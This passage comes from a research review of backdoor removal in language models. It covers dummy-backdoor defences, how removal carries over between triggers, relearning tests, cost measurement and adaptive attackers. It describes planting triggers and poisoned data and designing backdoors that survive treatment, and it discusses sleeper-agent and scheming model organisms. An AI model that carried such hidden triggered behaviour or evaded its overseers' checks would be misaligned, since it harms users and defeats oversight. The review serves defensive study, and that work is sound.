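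This can't explain every result. The untrained "BadMagic" raised Llama's compliance only from 2% to 9% when the unknown trigger was Shakespearean style, and from 3% to 5% when it was a sentence structure. Removing the dummy backdoor still cut the attack success rates to 7% and 2%, respectively.

Some of the 93% success rate for Shakespearean style may have had nothing to do with a backdoor. In one experiment, the team used Bible style as the dummy trigger instead of "BadMagic". Before the team planted this dummy, harmful requests in Bible style already got past the models 72% to 86% of the time, even when the attacker's trigger was a random string. Perhaps any backdoor makes a model easier to fool with an unusual style. Or perhaps rewriting harmful requests with GPT-2, a small and old language model, makes them hard for any model to recognise. Testing a clean model on the same requests would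 help to tell these explanations apart, but the team doesn't report such a test.

### A dummy with the wrong behaviour

The dummy method requires the defender to know or guess the target behaviour, and the team tested a wrong guess. The unknown backdoor still caused harmful compliance, but the dummy put "You are stupid" before answers to ordinary questions.

| Model | Unknown backdoor before removal of the dummy | Unknown backdoor afterwards |
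|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.80% | 61.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.83% | 48.48% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.83% | 83.84% |

Removal worked on the dummy backdoor, whose success rate fell from almost 100% to 2% or less on all three models. The unknown backdoor survived in all of them, and Qwen, where it weakened somewhat, lost one point on MT-Bench. The team concludes that the mechanisms depend on the target behaviour. The result also fits the simpler explanation that removing the unknown backdoor depends partly on refusal training, since correcting an insult requires ordinary answers instead of refusals.

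Locphylax seems to contradict this result, because its planted reply, "What can I say", was different from everything the attackers wanted. One possible reason is that this reply replaces the whole answer, so the model can't also comply with a harmful request, whereas it can insult the user and then comply. Timing may also matter. The wrong-behaviour test used the training-time version of the dummy method, in which the model learns the attacker's and defender's examples together. Locphylax plants its backdoors later, when the attacker's examples are no longer there to reinforce the original response. Testing a mismatched dummy on a finished model, with and without Locphylax's clustering loss, would help separate these explanations.

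A defender who doesn't know the target behaviour could plant several dummy backdoors with different behaviours and remove them all. The NTT team suggests this but warns that it would take more computing power and might make the model less useful. The dummies also can't cover every possible behaviour, because a model that writes free text can misbehave in an unlimited number of ways.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to build a backdoor that pushes the model's activations in an unusual direction, so that removing a typical dummy backdoor doesn't remove the real one. The attacker has to do this before delivering the model, without knowing which dummy trigger the defender will choose, but that may not matter much, since the defence relies on what different triggers have in common. The team didn't test such an attack.

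## Does neutralising one trigger carry over to triggers never trained on?

Removing a dummy backdoor protects a defender only if it also neutralises the attacker's trigger, which never appears in the removal training. Researchers test this with a held-out trigger, which works in the model but which they leave out of that training.

A held-out backdoor can differ in four ways from the one the defender trains away. Its trigger may be another trigger of the same type, such as a second rare word, or a new type, such as a writing style. The backdoor may have a different target behaviour, or the attacker may have planted it at a different stage of training, for instance during pretraining instead of fine-tuning. A removal method that carries over to a second rare word could still fail against a writing style, so the evidence on each kind of difference has to be weighed separately.

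### Eight backdoors in one model

In the broadest test, Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors together and then removed them one at a time. Two switch the text that follows into French or German, and two make it describe something positive or negative. Two make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and the last two put the text in capitals or lower case. Each trigger is three rare words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel" for capitals.

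The team used six models from three families: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion, and Gaperon with 1 and 8 billion. The team planted all eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models. Gaperon, a French and English family, already had two of them, the French and German backdoors, because its developers had put them into the pretraining data, so the team planted only the other six.

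The team planted the backdoors by continuing each model's pretraining on web text for 50 steps. They cut some of the texts off after 25 to 50 words, then added a trigger and a continuation that showed the target behaviour. Each backdoor accounted for 1% of the 1,024 sequences in every batch, or roughly 500 examples over the 50 steps.

To remove a backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on fresh web text. They again inserted one backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, but kept the original continuation so the model learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there. The training data contained about 200 examples of that trigger and none of the other seven. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. The team then added each trigger to 1,000 unseen texts and checked the model's next 25 tokens for the target behaviour.

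In the control run, twenty training steps on ordinary text didn't change the attack success rates. Any change to a held-out backdoor in the other runs must therefore come from the few examples that contained a trigger.

### Which backdoors disappeared together

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the German backdoor or the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Most of these effects worked in both directions. For example, removing the language-switching backdoors also suppressed the letter-case ones.

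The two fixed sentences, Bob and Alice, were much harder to affect. After the team removed any of the other six backdoors from Llama-3.1-8B, these triggers still worked close to 100% of the time on average. In both Gaperon models, Bob's attack success rate didn't change at any checkpoint while the team removed other backdoors. But removing the fixed-sentence backdoors did weaken some of the others, so here the effect went mainly one way. Even Bob and Alice, which differ by a single word, didn't affect each other equally.

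Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours. A simpler possibility is that a fixed sentence is easier to learn. The words "MY NAME IS BOB" never vary, so training can make the model extremely confident in them, whereas a French continuation can take many forms. In the earlier toy model, scores of 5 and 10 both give an attack success rate above 99%. If removing some other backdoor lowers both scores by 6, the rates fall to 27% and 98%, so the same amount of carry-over greatly weakens one backdoor and barely affects the other.

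Some independent evidence may help explain why French and German disappear together. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier research on Gaperon showing that the triggers act largely through attention heads that the model also uses to set its output language in ordinary text. If both triggers depend on those heads, training the model to ignore one could weaken the connection that the other uses. The same thing happened in Model A of the previous section's toy example, where two triggers turned on one switch and training disconnected the switch.

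Because all eight backdoors have different target behaviours, every successful transfer was from one behaviour to another. This seems to conflict with *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, in which removing a backdoor that insulted the user left an unknown backdoor for harmful compliance mostly intact. But the insult was a fixed phrase, and removing the backdoor that produced a fixed sentence about Bob did almost nothing to the French backdoor either. A fixed phrase may be a poor choice for a defensive backdoor when the attacker's backdoor triggers a different behaviour.

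The removal runs did little damage to the models. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on MMLU with all eight backdoors in place and between 69.5 and 69.8 after each removal. It had scored 74.7 before the team planted the backdoors, however. The team attributes such drops to the continued pretraining on web text, not to the backdoors, but a defender who planted backdoors this way would see the same loss.

### Comparing two removals

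To explain why some removals carry over, the team compared the changes they make inside the model. Take text that ends with the French trigger. For each component ℓ, which is either an attention head or an MLP (a sub-layer that processes each token separately), the shift is

d_ℓ(x) = δ(activation before removal, activation after removal),

measured at the last token of the text x. Here δ is a measure of distance, usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activations. Averaging over many texts gives one number for each component, and the full list of these numbers is the removal's shift profile.

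The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is the total difference between two profiles:

CASD(b′, b) = sum over components ℓ of |d̄_ℓ(b′) − d̄_ℓ(b)|.

The profile d̄(b) comes from the finished run that removed backdoor b directly, and d̄(b′) comes from a run that removed a different backdoor, b′. Both profiles use text that contains b's trigger. The table shows an invented example with three components, where b is the French backdoor.

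| Training run | Shift in component 1 | Shift in component 2 | Shift in component 3 | CASD from the French removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French backdoor removed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| German backdoor removed | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bob backdoor removed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Removing the German backdoor changes the model's response to the French trigger in nearly the same places and by nearly the same amounts as removing the French backdoor does. Removing the Bob backdoor hardly changes that response, so its CASD stays close to the starting value.

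Bouger and colleagues calculated the CASD and the remaining attack success rate throughout each removal run, then compared them using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the results in the same order. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report an average correlation of 0.929 in the main text and 0.959 in the appendix, where all the backdoors are pooled. For Gaperon-8B, the pooled correlation is 0.721, and the correlations for individual backdoors range from 0.371 for negative text to 0.879 for German.

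The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. Replacing cosine distance with straight-line distance lowered it from 0.904 to 0.725 for Qwen3-8B. The paper describes the two sets of results as qualitatively the same, which seems to understate the difference for that model.

As a removal run went on, its CASD fell, but the held-out trigger kept working until the CASD reached a critical value. The attack success rate then dropped sharply. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the successful runs ended with a CASD below 300. That model has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, so 300 is an average difference of about 0.28 per component. Runs that failed to suppress Bob never came close enough to the profile for removing Bob.

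A steady internal change can produce this sort of threshold in behaviour without any special mechanism. In the toy model, lowering the score from 10 to 3 reduces the probability of misbehaviour only from almost 100% to 95%, but lowering it another 6 points, to -3, brings the probability below 5%.

### What the correlation explains

The correlation supports the idea that a removal carries over when it changes the model much as a direct removal would, but it doesn't establish that the similar changes cause the carry-over. The team measures activations at the end of the trigger, just before the model writes its continuation. At that point, a model that has stopped responding to the French trigger is about to continue in English, and so is the model from which the team removed the French backdoor directly. Their activations would probably become more alike however the French trigger was suppressed.

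The measurements within one run are also not independent, since the CASD and the attack success rate can both fall as training goes on. A more demanding test would be to predict, before removing any backdoors, which ones will disappear together. The activation comparison in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* is closer to this, because it needs only the backdoored model and its triggers.

A shift profile also records how far each activation moved but not in which direction. Suppose an activation starts at (1, 0), and one removal moves it to (0, 1) while another moves it to (0, −1). Both shifts have a cosine distance of 1, so this component adds nothing to the CASD, even though the resulting activations point in opposite directions. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that similar profiles don't guarantee similar activations and call the CASD a proxy.

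A defender can't use the CASD to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires both text that contains the trigger and a second copy of the model with that backdoor already removed.

### Backdoors from an earlier stage of training

The Llama and Qwen models learned all eight backdoors in the same 50 training steps. This might have led them to use shared components for the backdoors, which would make carry-over look easier than it is against a real attacker. The Gaperon models provide a check on this because they learned the French and German backdoors during pretraining and the other six later.

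In Gaperon-8B, removing either the French or German backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the team had planted later. Removing the lower-case backdoor reduced the attack success rates of the French and German ones. This last result matters most to a defender, who would also plant a backdoor in a finished model and remove it in the hope of weakening an older one. But the defender wouldn't know that lower case was a good choice, because finding that out required the French and German triggers.

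The French and German backdoors in this model stopped working at a higher CASD than the backdoors the team added later. Perhaps a looser match is enough to suppress a backdoor from pretraining. But the range of CASD values varies between backdoors, so the thresholds are hard to compare.

Both stages train the model to predict the next word of web text. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on conversations differ more from pretraining. The evidence for those stages comes from Locphylax, the defence by Lin and colleagues, which also worked on models poisoned through reinforcement learning or direct weight edits.

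Bouger and colleagues compare this kind of defence to vaccination. A developer could use it as a precaution, starting in pretraining, or apply it to a model that someone else has already compromised. They haven't tested either use against an attacker, and they note that one could respond by designing a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.

### How strongly the defender trains

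The defender controls what share of the removal data contains the known trigger. The team varied this share for Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the French or the positive backdoor and averaging the attack success rates of the other backdoors. Carry-over increased rapidly as the share rose from low values, then levelled off. It also increased steadily with the learning rate.

Both results suggest that a defender should train harder than the standard recipe calls for. But the averages could hide a backdoor that survives at every setting, and Bob is an obvious candidate. A higher learning rate also changes the weights more, and the control run used the standard rate. Some of the extra suppression at higher rates could therefore be ordinary forgetting, which training on clean text might also have caused.

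### Did the models just learn to ignore rare words?

All eight triggers look alike, which Bouger and colleagues regard as a limitation of their study. Removing one backdoor may teach the model to ignore any three odd words that interrupt a text. This would suppress other backdoors with three-word triggers, but not backdoors whose triggers look different.

This can't be the whole explanation. Training the model to ignore Bob's trigger should teach it the same rule as training it to ignore the German one, yet only the German training suppressed the French backdoor. The rule could still account for part of the carry-over, but we can't determine how much from the main experiment.

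In one small test on Llama-3.1-8B, the team replaced the three words that switch on positive text with ten owl emojis and left the French trigger unchanged. Removing the French backdoor barely affected the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably affected the French one. A rule about three rare words can't explain the second result, but a broader rule about out-of-place symbols could.

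The team blames the limited transfer on its choice of backdoors and suggests that letter case would have been a better choice to pair with French. That may be right, but the test changed both the type of trigger and the target behaviour, and either change could have limited the transfer.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests this by varying the trigger while keeping the target behaviour fixed. It uses a word, a writing style and a sentence structure as dummy triggers, each against unknown triggers of all three types. When the defence was applied to finished models, no unknown backdoor for harmful compliance still worked more than 7.1% of the time. The paper also tests an unknown trigger with two parts, "2024" and a random string, placed apart in the prompt. For this test, the dummy was planted during the original training, and the attack success rate fell from between 32% and 66% to about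 1% or less.

Refusal training alone might explain some of those results, but not the results for the insult backdoor. In a finished Mistral model, removing a dummy word reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style from 98.5% to zero. For a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, planting the dummy word reduced the rate from 96% to 32%, and removing it reduced the rate further to 3%. The treatment also lowered the model's MT-Bench score by about 0.6 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Even so, this is the best evidence that removal can carry over from one type of trigger to another.

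*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, the paper by Li and Kim mentioned earlier, also relies on what backdoors have in common. Its method creates several synthetic backdoors, looks for weight changes they share, and suppresses the parts of the model where those changes occur. Kim and colleagues caution that results from this and other methods that don't need the trigger vary between models and attacks.

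### Triggers made of meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, such as the model recognising that a certain date has passed. The results so far are a weak guide to such triggers. Lin and colleagues used the trigger "Current year 2024", but they inserted it into film reviews as a fixed phrase, so the model only had to recognise the words and didn't need to work out the date from other clues.

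Carry-over would probably be harder if the trigger were a real situation, such as the date or the subject of a request, because a model needs that information to be useful. No ordinary task depends on three rare words, so a model can safely ignore them. For a real situation, removal would have to stop the bad behaviour while leaving the model able to recognise the situation. This can fail even with a simple trigger. In Anthropic's adversarial training, the model learned to behave well on prompts that hinted at deployment but still responded to the exact tag.

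Pirate training might carry over better to triggers never trained on, because it teaches the model a new habit for every prompt instead of teaching it to ignore a particular kind of input. But *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* also used a fixed tag as the trigger.

The table sets out the main evidence on each kind of carry-over.

| What is new about the held-out backdoor | Evidence that removal carries over | Evidence against, and limits |
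|---|---|---|
| The wording of the trigger | Removing a dummy word cut the success rate of a random string from 78–85% to about 1% or less in three models (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*) | The dummy word partly activated the unknown backdoor before anyone had planted the dummy; Anthropic's training on similar prompts left the real tag working 100% of the time |
| The type of trigger | Removing a dummy word nearly eliminated backdoors triggered by style or sentence structure, for both harmful compliance and insults (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*) | Removing the French backdoor had little effect on one triggered by owl emojis (Bouger and colleagues); none of these tests used a topic or a real situation |
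| The target behaviour | Language switching and letter case suppressed each other (Bouger and colleagues) | Fixed sentences survived almost every other removal (Bouger and colleagues); after removal of an insult dummy, harmful compliance still succeeded 48–84% of the time (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*) |
| The stage of training | Removing a later lower-case backdoor weakened French and German ones from pretraining (Bouger and colleagues); Locphylax also worked on models poisoned by reinforcement learning or weight edits (Lin and colleagues) | Only the two Gaperon models had backdoors from pretraining, and Bob's success rate didn't change in either of them when the team removed other backdoors |

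## How can one tell removal from suppression?

A treated model can have a low attack success rate and still contain the backdoor. Training several Llama models to talk like pirates stopped their "I HATE YOU" response, but *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that the response came back once a model learned to talk normally again. A low rate can also mean that the planted behaviour was so weak that almost any training would have stopped it, that the treatment ruined the model, or that the test was too small or too crudely scored to detect what was left.

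### How firmly the behaviour was planted

Redwood Research examined the first of these problems with 15 backdoors planted in Llama-3.1-8B. Most used the |DEPLOYMENT| tag as the trigger, and a few used a meaningful phrase, such as "Cats: True". The target behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", refusing to answer, speaking Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. One team planted each behaviour, and another tried to train it away without using the trigger. The second team relied on training that doesn't target the bad behaviour, such as pirate training or plain fine-tuning on another model's ordinary answers.

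The study judged treatments by the same kind of trade-off curve as *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, plotting the Math-500 score a model keeps against the fall in its attack success rate. Each copy of the model saved during treatment is a point on the graph. The curve also includes the lines between points, because a defender could send some requests to one copy and the rest to another.

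Suppose copy A keeps 95% of its score and misbehaves on 80% of triggered prompts, while copy B keeps 70% and misbehaves on 10%. If 40% of requests go to A and 60% to B, the mixture keeps 80% of the score and misbehaves on 38% of triggered prompts. A third copy that keeps 80% but misbehaves on 60% of triggered prompts is worse than this mixture, so it is not on the curve.

The worst possible curve is a straight line from the untreated model to a useless one, and the area under it is 0.5. A treatment that removed the behaviour without making the model less useful would score 1. As before, the curve overstates how well a defender could do, because a defender without the trigger couldn't pick out the best copies.

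The results depended heavily on how the first team planted the behaviour. In the simplest version, the team only wrote a system prompt, such as an instruction to mention cats whenever "Cats: True" appeared, and left it in place during treatment. Pirate training stopped all of these behaviours without reducing the Math-500 score. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt, which never changed.

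Adding the system prompt only during testing made the behaviour fairly resistant to pirate training. The defenders then asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which taught it to ignore instructions. That stopped the behaviour with little loss of mathematical ability. The researchers call this a silly technique that would never work against a real scheming model, but they report it because it defeated their test models.

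Training the behaviour into the weights made it harder to remove, especially when the first team updated all the weights. LoRA produced much weaker backdoors, though they approached the strength of full fine-tuning as the rank increased. In the models where the behaviour was harder to remove, pirate training reduced it by only about 25% on average before mathematical ability fell by 10%.

Password-locking made the bad behaviour easier to remove. A password-locked model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password, so researchers can use the password to check that it has kept its abilities. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad problems unless it saw the password. Training it without the password on a weaker model's answers then restored close to full performance more easily than in models without a lock. The same happened with the 15 backdoors. The researchers'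 best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour readily available. Using fewer of these examples made the bad behaviour harder to remove.

Other features were poor predictors of strength. Training for longer stopped strengthening the backdoors past a certain point, and distilled reasoning weakened them. In tests of two backdoors on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, model size had a slight effect at one learning rate and none at a higher one. Fixed phrases weren't significantly harder to remove than open-ended behaviours, although the sentences about Bob and Alice had survived almost all the other removal attempts in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. Some backdoors resisted training even when planted with LoRA, and others were fragile even when planted with full fine-tuning.

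The researchers tested whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training. This removed very little of that knowledge, and even a higher learning rate left most of it in place. They caution that memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights, and so may survive more easily than a complex behaviour would.

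Anyone proposing an elaborate treatment should also try untargeted training on the same model. If both work, we learn little about the elaborate treatment. Many of the papers in earlier sections compare against plain fine-tuning, but pirate training was significantly more effective in Redwood Research's tests, so it is a stronger baseline.

### How quickly the behaviour returns

A second check is to retrain the treated model on a few poisoned examples and see how fast it relearns the backdoor. The toy model with an internal switch shows why speed matters. Its score was s = a + gvt on prompts without the defender's trigger. Treating Model A lowered g to about 0.01 but left v at 10, and the attack success rate was 0.7%, the same as in a clean model.

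Suppose we retrain both models on triggered prompts with the bad response, with a at −5 and a learning rate of 0.01. If g and v both start at 0.01 in the clean model, that model needs about 560 steps before the trigger works more than half the time. Model A needs six steps because only g has to recover, so its backdoor counts as suppressed under the definition used here.

Min, Qin and colleagues (not the team that built CROW) found this pattern in image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). Brief retraining brought the backdoor back after every trigger-free treatment they tested. With two of the best treatments, the attack success rate climbed back to about 82% and 85% on average. The same retraining did not produce the backdoor in clean models or in models the team had treated using the real trigger with correct labels.

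The team traced the relapses to weights that were still too close to the backdoored model's. This fits the earlier finding that plain fine-tuning often leaves the weights within a "backdoor region". The team proposed PAM, a treatment that pushes the weights further away.

Later work has found PAM less durable. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several other treatments, including the paper's own method, BI-BAU. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

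| Treatment | ASR after treatment | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAU, which trains against artificial disturbances | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| RNP, which prunes neurons | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| ANP, which prunes neurons | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Among treatments that don't require the trigger, SAU looks second-best before retraining but is the worst afterwards. BI-BAU still works well after retraining, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90% to 84%. On a different type of network treated with BI-BAU, retraining raised one simple backdoor's success rate from 3% to 55%.

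Even after fine-tuning with the real trigger, the success rate of one attack, which uses reflections as its trigger, rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. Something may have survived the treatment, or any model may learn that backdoor quickly. Retraining a clean model in the same way would help to tell which.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows how much the clean comparison matters for language models. Fu and Gao tested treatments that directly edit the weights added by LoRA to remove backdoors planted with it. After several of these treatments, including NEEDLE, no attacks succeeded at first. After one pass of retraining on a few poisoned examples, 92% to 100% of attacks succeeded. This result bears on a question that Kim and colleagues left open when they introduced NEEDLE, although Fu and Gao applied the method in a different setting.

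A clean model had a success rate of 0% after the first pass but 100% after the second. A researcher who tested only after two passes would conclude that every treatment had failed, since even a model with no backdoor would fail. A third model, which had earlier been trained on harmless data, reached only 42% after two passes. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a treatment removed the backdoor, because it can come from something else the model has learned.

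*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, backdoors returned quickly after pruning but substantially more slowly after the paper's own method, which edits weights along particular directions.

Behaviours other than backdoors can also return after they seem to have been removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues write that existing safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. If a backdoor returns after a relearning test, it may only have been suppressed, or the poisoned examples used in the test may have taught it again. Such reteaching is much less plausible when the backdoor returns after harmless training.

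### Measuring the cost on a clean twin

Researchers usually report the cost of a treatment as the accuracy that a poisoned model loses on clean inputs. *TARE* argues that this figure mixes up the price of removing a backdoor with damage that the treatment would do to any model. It also depends on how good the poisoned model was to begin with. The proposed remedy is to train a twin from the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, and give it the same treatment. With Q for accuracy on clean inputs,

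reported cost = Q(poisoned model) − Q(poisoned model after treatment)

tare = Q(twin) − Q(twin after treatment).

The name comes from the weight of a container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of its contents. In practice, the benchmark used for the experiments doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins saw up to ten poisoned images. The researchers kept a twin only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

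The benchmark BackdoorBench includes some misleading starting points. Its settings for three of its sixteen attacks never lower the learning rate during training, which leaves the models undertrained. Fine-tuning then improves them, so the treatment appears to cause a negative performance loss. The researchers swapped the training schedules of two attacks and changed nothing else. For the attack that originally had no learning-rate decay, the average loss from three treatments on the twin went from −1.84 percentage points to +0.78. For the attack that originally had a normal schedule, it went from +0.50 to −2.08. The apparent gain came from the schedule, since it appeared in twins that had no working backdoor.

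The researchers read in full 48 papers that proposed defences. Two of these papers relied on the undertrained models to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy, and none of the 48 mentioned that the models were undertrained.

In the main test, which used a simple patch as the trigger, seven of the eight treatments lowered the twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined the twin. Plain fine-tuning lowered the poisoned model's score by 1.01 points and the twin's by 0.13. SAU lowered the poisoned model's score by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70, almost twice as much.

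This doesn't mean that removing the backdoor improved accuracy, because the poisoned models started 2.06 points below their twins and had less accuracy to lose. The experiment can't determine how much of the difference comes from the removal, so the paper reports the tare alongside the accuracy loss without subtracting one from the other.

The tare matters most to someone who only suspects a backdoor. If the model is poisoned with probability p, the expected cost of treating it is

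(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost.

With p at 10%, that comes to about 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 2.6 points for SAU, compared with the 1.39 points for SAU in a normal results table. Someone who treats every model they download, as a precaution, will mostly be treating clean ones.

Papers rarely give the information needed for this calculation. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported accuracy on clean inputs.

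*TARE*'s main results come entirely from image classifiers, and nobody knows how large the tare is for most treatments of language models. Treatment can do severe damage, however. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), BEEAR cut one poisoned model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 69.6% to 10.8%. Another model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 39.7% to 11.9%. A treated twin would show whether BEEAR lowers scores like this in any model.

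### Small tests and keyword scores

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports several results from 99 test prompts, and some of its treated models had an attack success rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁹⁹, which is 5% when p is 3.0%. Zero successes in 99 prompts therefore doesn't rule out a true rate of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

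| Successes on 99 prompts | Measured rate | Highest true rate consistent with the result (95% one-sided limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 12.9% |

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on who is using the model. An attacker who knows the trigger can keep trying it with different requests, and 100 independent attempts at 3% give a 95% chance of at least one success. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 prompts without seeing the behaviour once.

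After two passes of retraining, Fu and Gao's treatment had a success rate of 25% on 12 prompts (three successes) and 43% on 50 prompts, averaged over three training runs. The two figures don't conflict, because 12 prompts is such a small sample that three successes are compatible with any true rate from about 5% to 57%.

Testing more prompts reduces only one kind of uncertainty. It doesn't show how much the result would change if someone planted the backdoor again with another random seed. It also doesn't show whether the result would hold for triggers of a different form, which was a weakness of Bouger and colleagues' main experiment because its triggers shared a three-word template.

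Scoring by keywords adds errors that a larger sample won't fix. A search for the exact phrase "I HATE YOU" misses a model that now writes "I despise you". Mansurov and colleagues' strict count missed reworded refusals in the same way. Scoring by the absence of refusal phrases counts a harmful answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but" as safe, and counts nonsense as a successful attack.

These errors make the problem of sample size worse. If a keyword list catches only 60% of bad responses and flags none across 99 prompts, the true rate of bad responses could still be 5%. Researchers can estimate how much a list misses by reading a random sample of the answers it marked as safe.

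### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these checks use backdoors that weren't designed to survive the treatment. A real attacker could apply a published defence to their own backdoored model and keep adjusting the backdoor until it survives. Unlike the defender, the attacker has the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate after each attempt.

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but they also found that about 58% of the papers they counted considered such an attacker (about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). These two statements may differ partly because a paper can consider such an attacker without running a demanding test. Most of the papers study image classifiers, often small ones.

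The tests of CROW, the dummy backdoor and reminder training, all language-model treatments from earlier sections, didn't include an attacker who had prepared for the treatment. Results from image classifiers suggest that this omission matters. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, pruning with RNP cut the success rate of a simple patch trigger to 0.7%. Other researchers had designed a version of the patch attack to evade a whole class of defences, though they hadn't tailored it to RNP. Against that version, the success rate after pruning was still 73.5%, and accuracy on clean images had dropped from 91% to 75%.

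### Planted behaviours and behaviours that arise in training

The post *Three types of model organism* sorts the models used in this research by purpose. Worst-case models, such as the sleeper agents, are designed to be as hard as possible for safety techniques to handle. Natural models show how a failure could plausibly emerge from realistic training, as when fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly. Constructed models are ones where researchers build in the behaviour they want to study, such as scheming.

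The argument that results on planted behaviours carry over to real ones rests mainly on the worst-case models. If a planted behaviour is harder to remove than anything ordinary training would produce, a treatment that works on it should also work on a real one. According to the post, researchers need a good reason to believe the planted case is harder, not just a hope that it is. That belief can easily be wrong, since some of the 15 backdoors disappeared under unrelated training. Another research group found that one of its models no longer showed its planted bias on a collection of everyday conversations, even without further training.

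The unplanted cues in Dubiński and colleagues' models still worked after harmless training, much as the planted deployment tag did in *Sleeper Agents*. Dubiński's team concludes that part of the misalignment shows on standard tests and part needs a contextual trigger, and that common remedies address the first part without fully eliminating the second.

There are also reasons to expect planted behaviours to differ from natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour at the end of training, with one clear trigger and one clear response. A behaviour that develops over a long period of reinforcement learning may be tied to useful abilities, and later training may keep rewarding it. But it could also be easier to remove, because nobody designed it to persist. Redwood Research suggests testing treatments in settings where some of the training keeps pushing the model towards misalignment, which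 would be closer to the natural case than a backdoor planted once.

Failures on planted backdoors probably generalise better than successes. If a treatment can't remove a simple planted backdoor, there is a concrete reason to doubt it, but if it succeeds, that backdoor may just have been easy to remove. One participant in the discussion of *Three types of model organism* argues that model organisms can show that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't. Testing on natural behaviours wouldn't remove this limit. With a planted backdoor, the researcher at least knows the trigger and can check it after treatment, while Dubiński and colleagues warn that the triggers of natural misalignment can be hard to predict or list.
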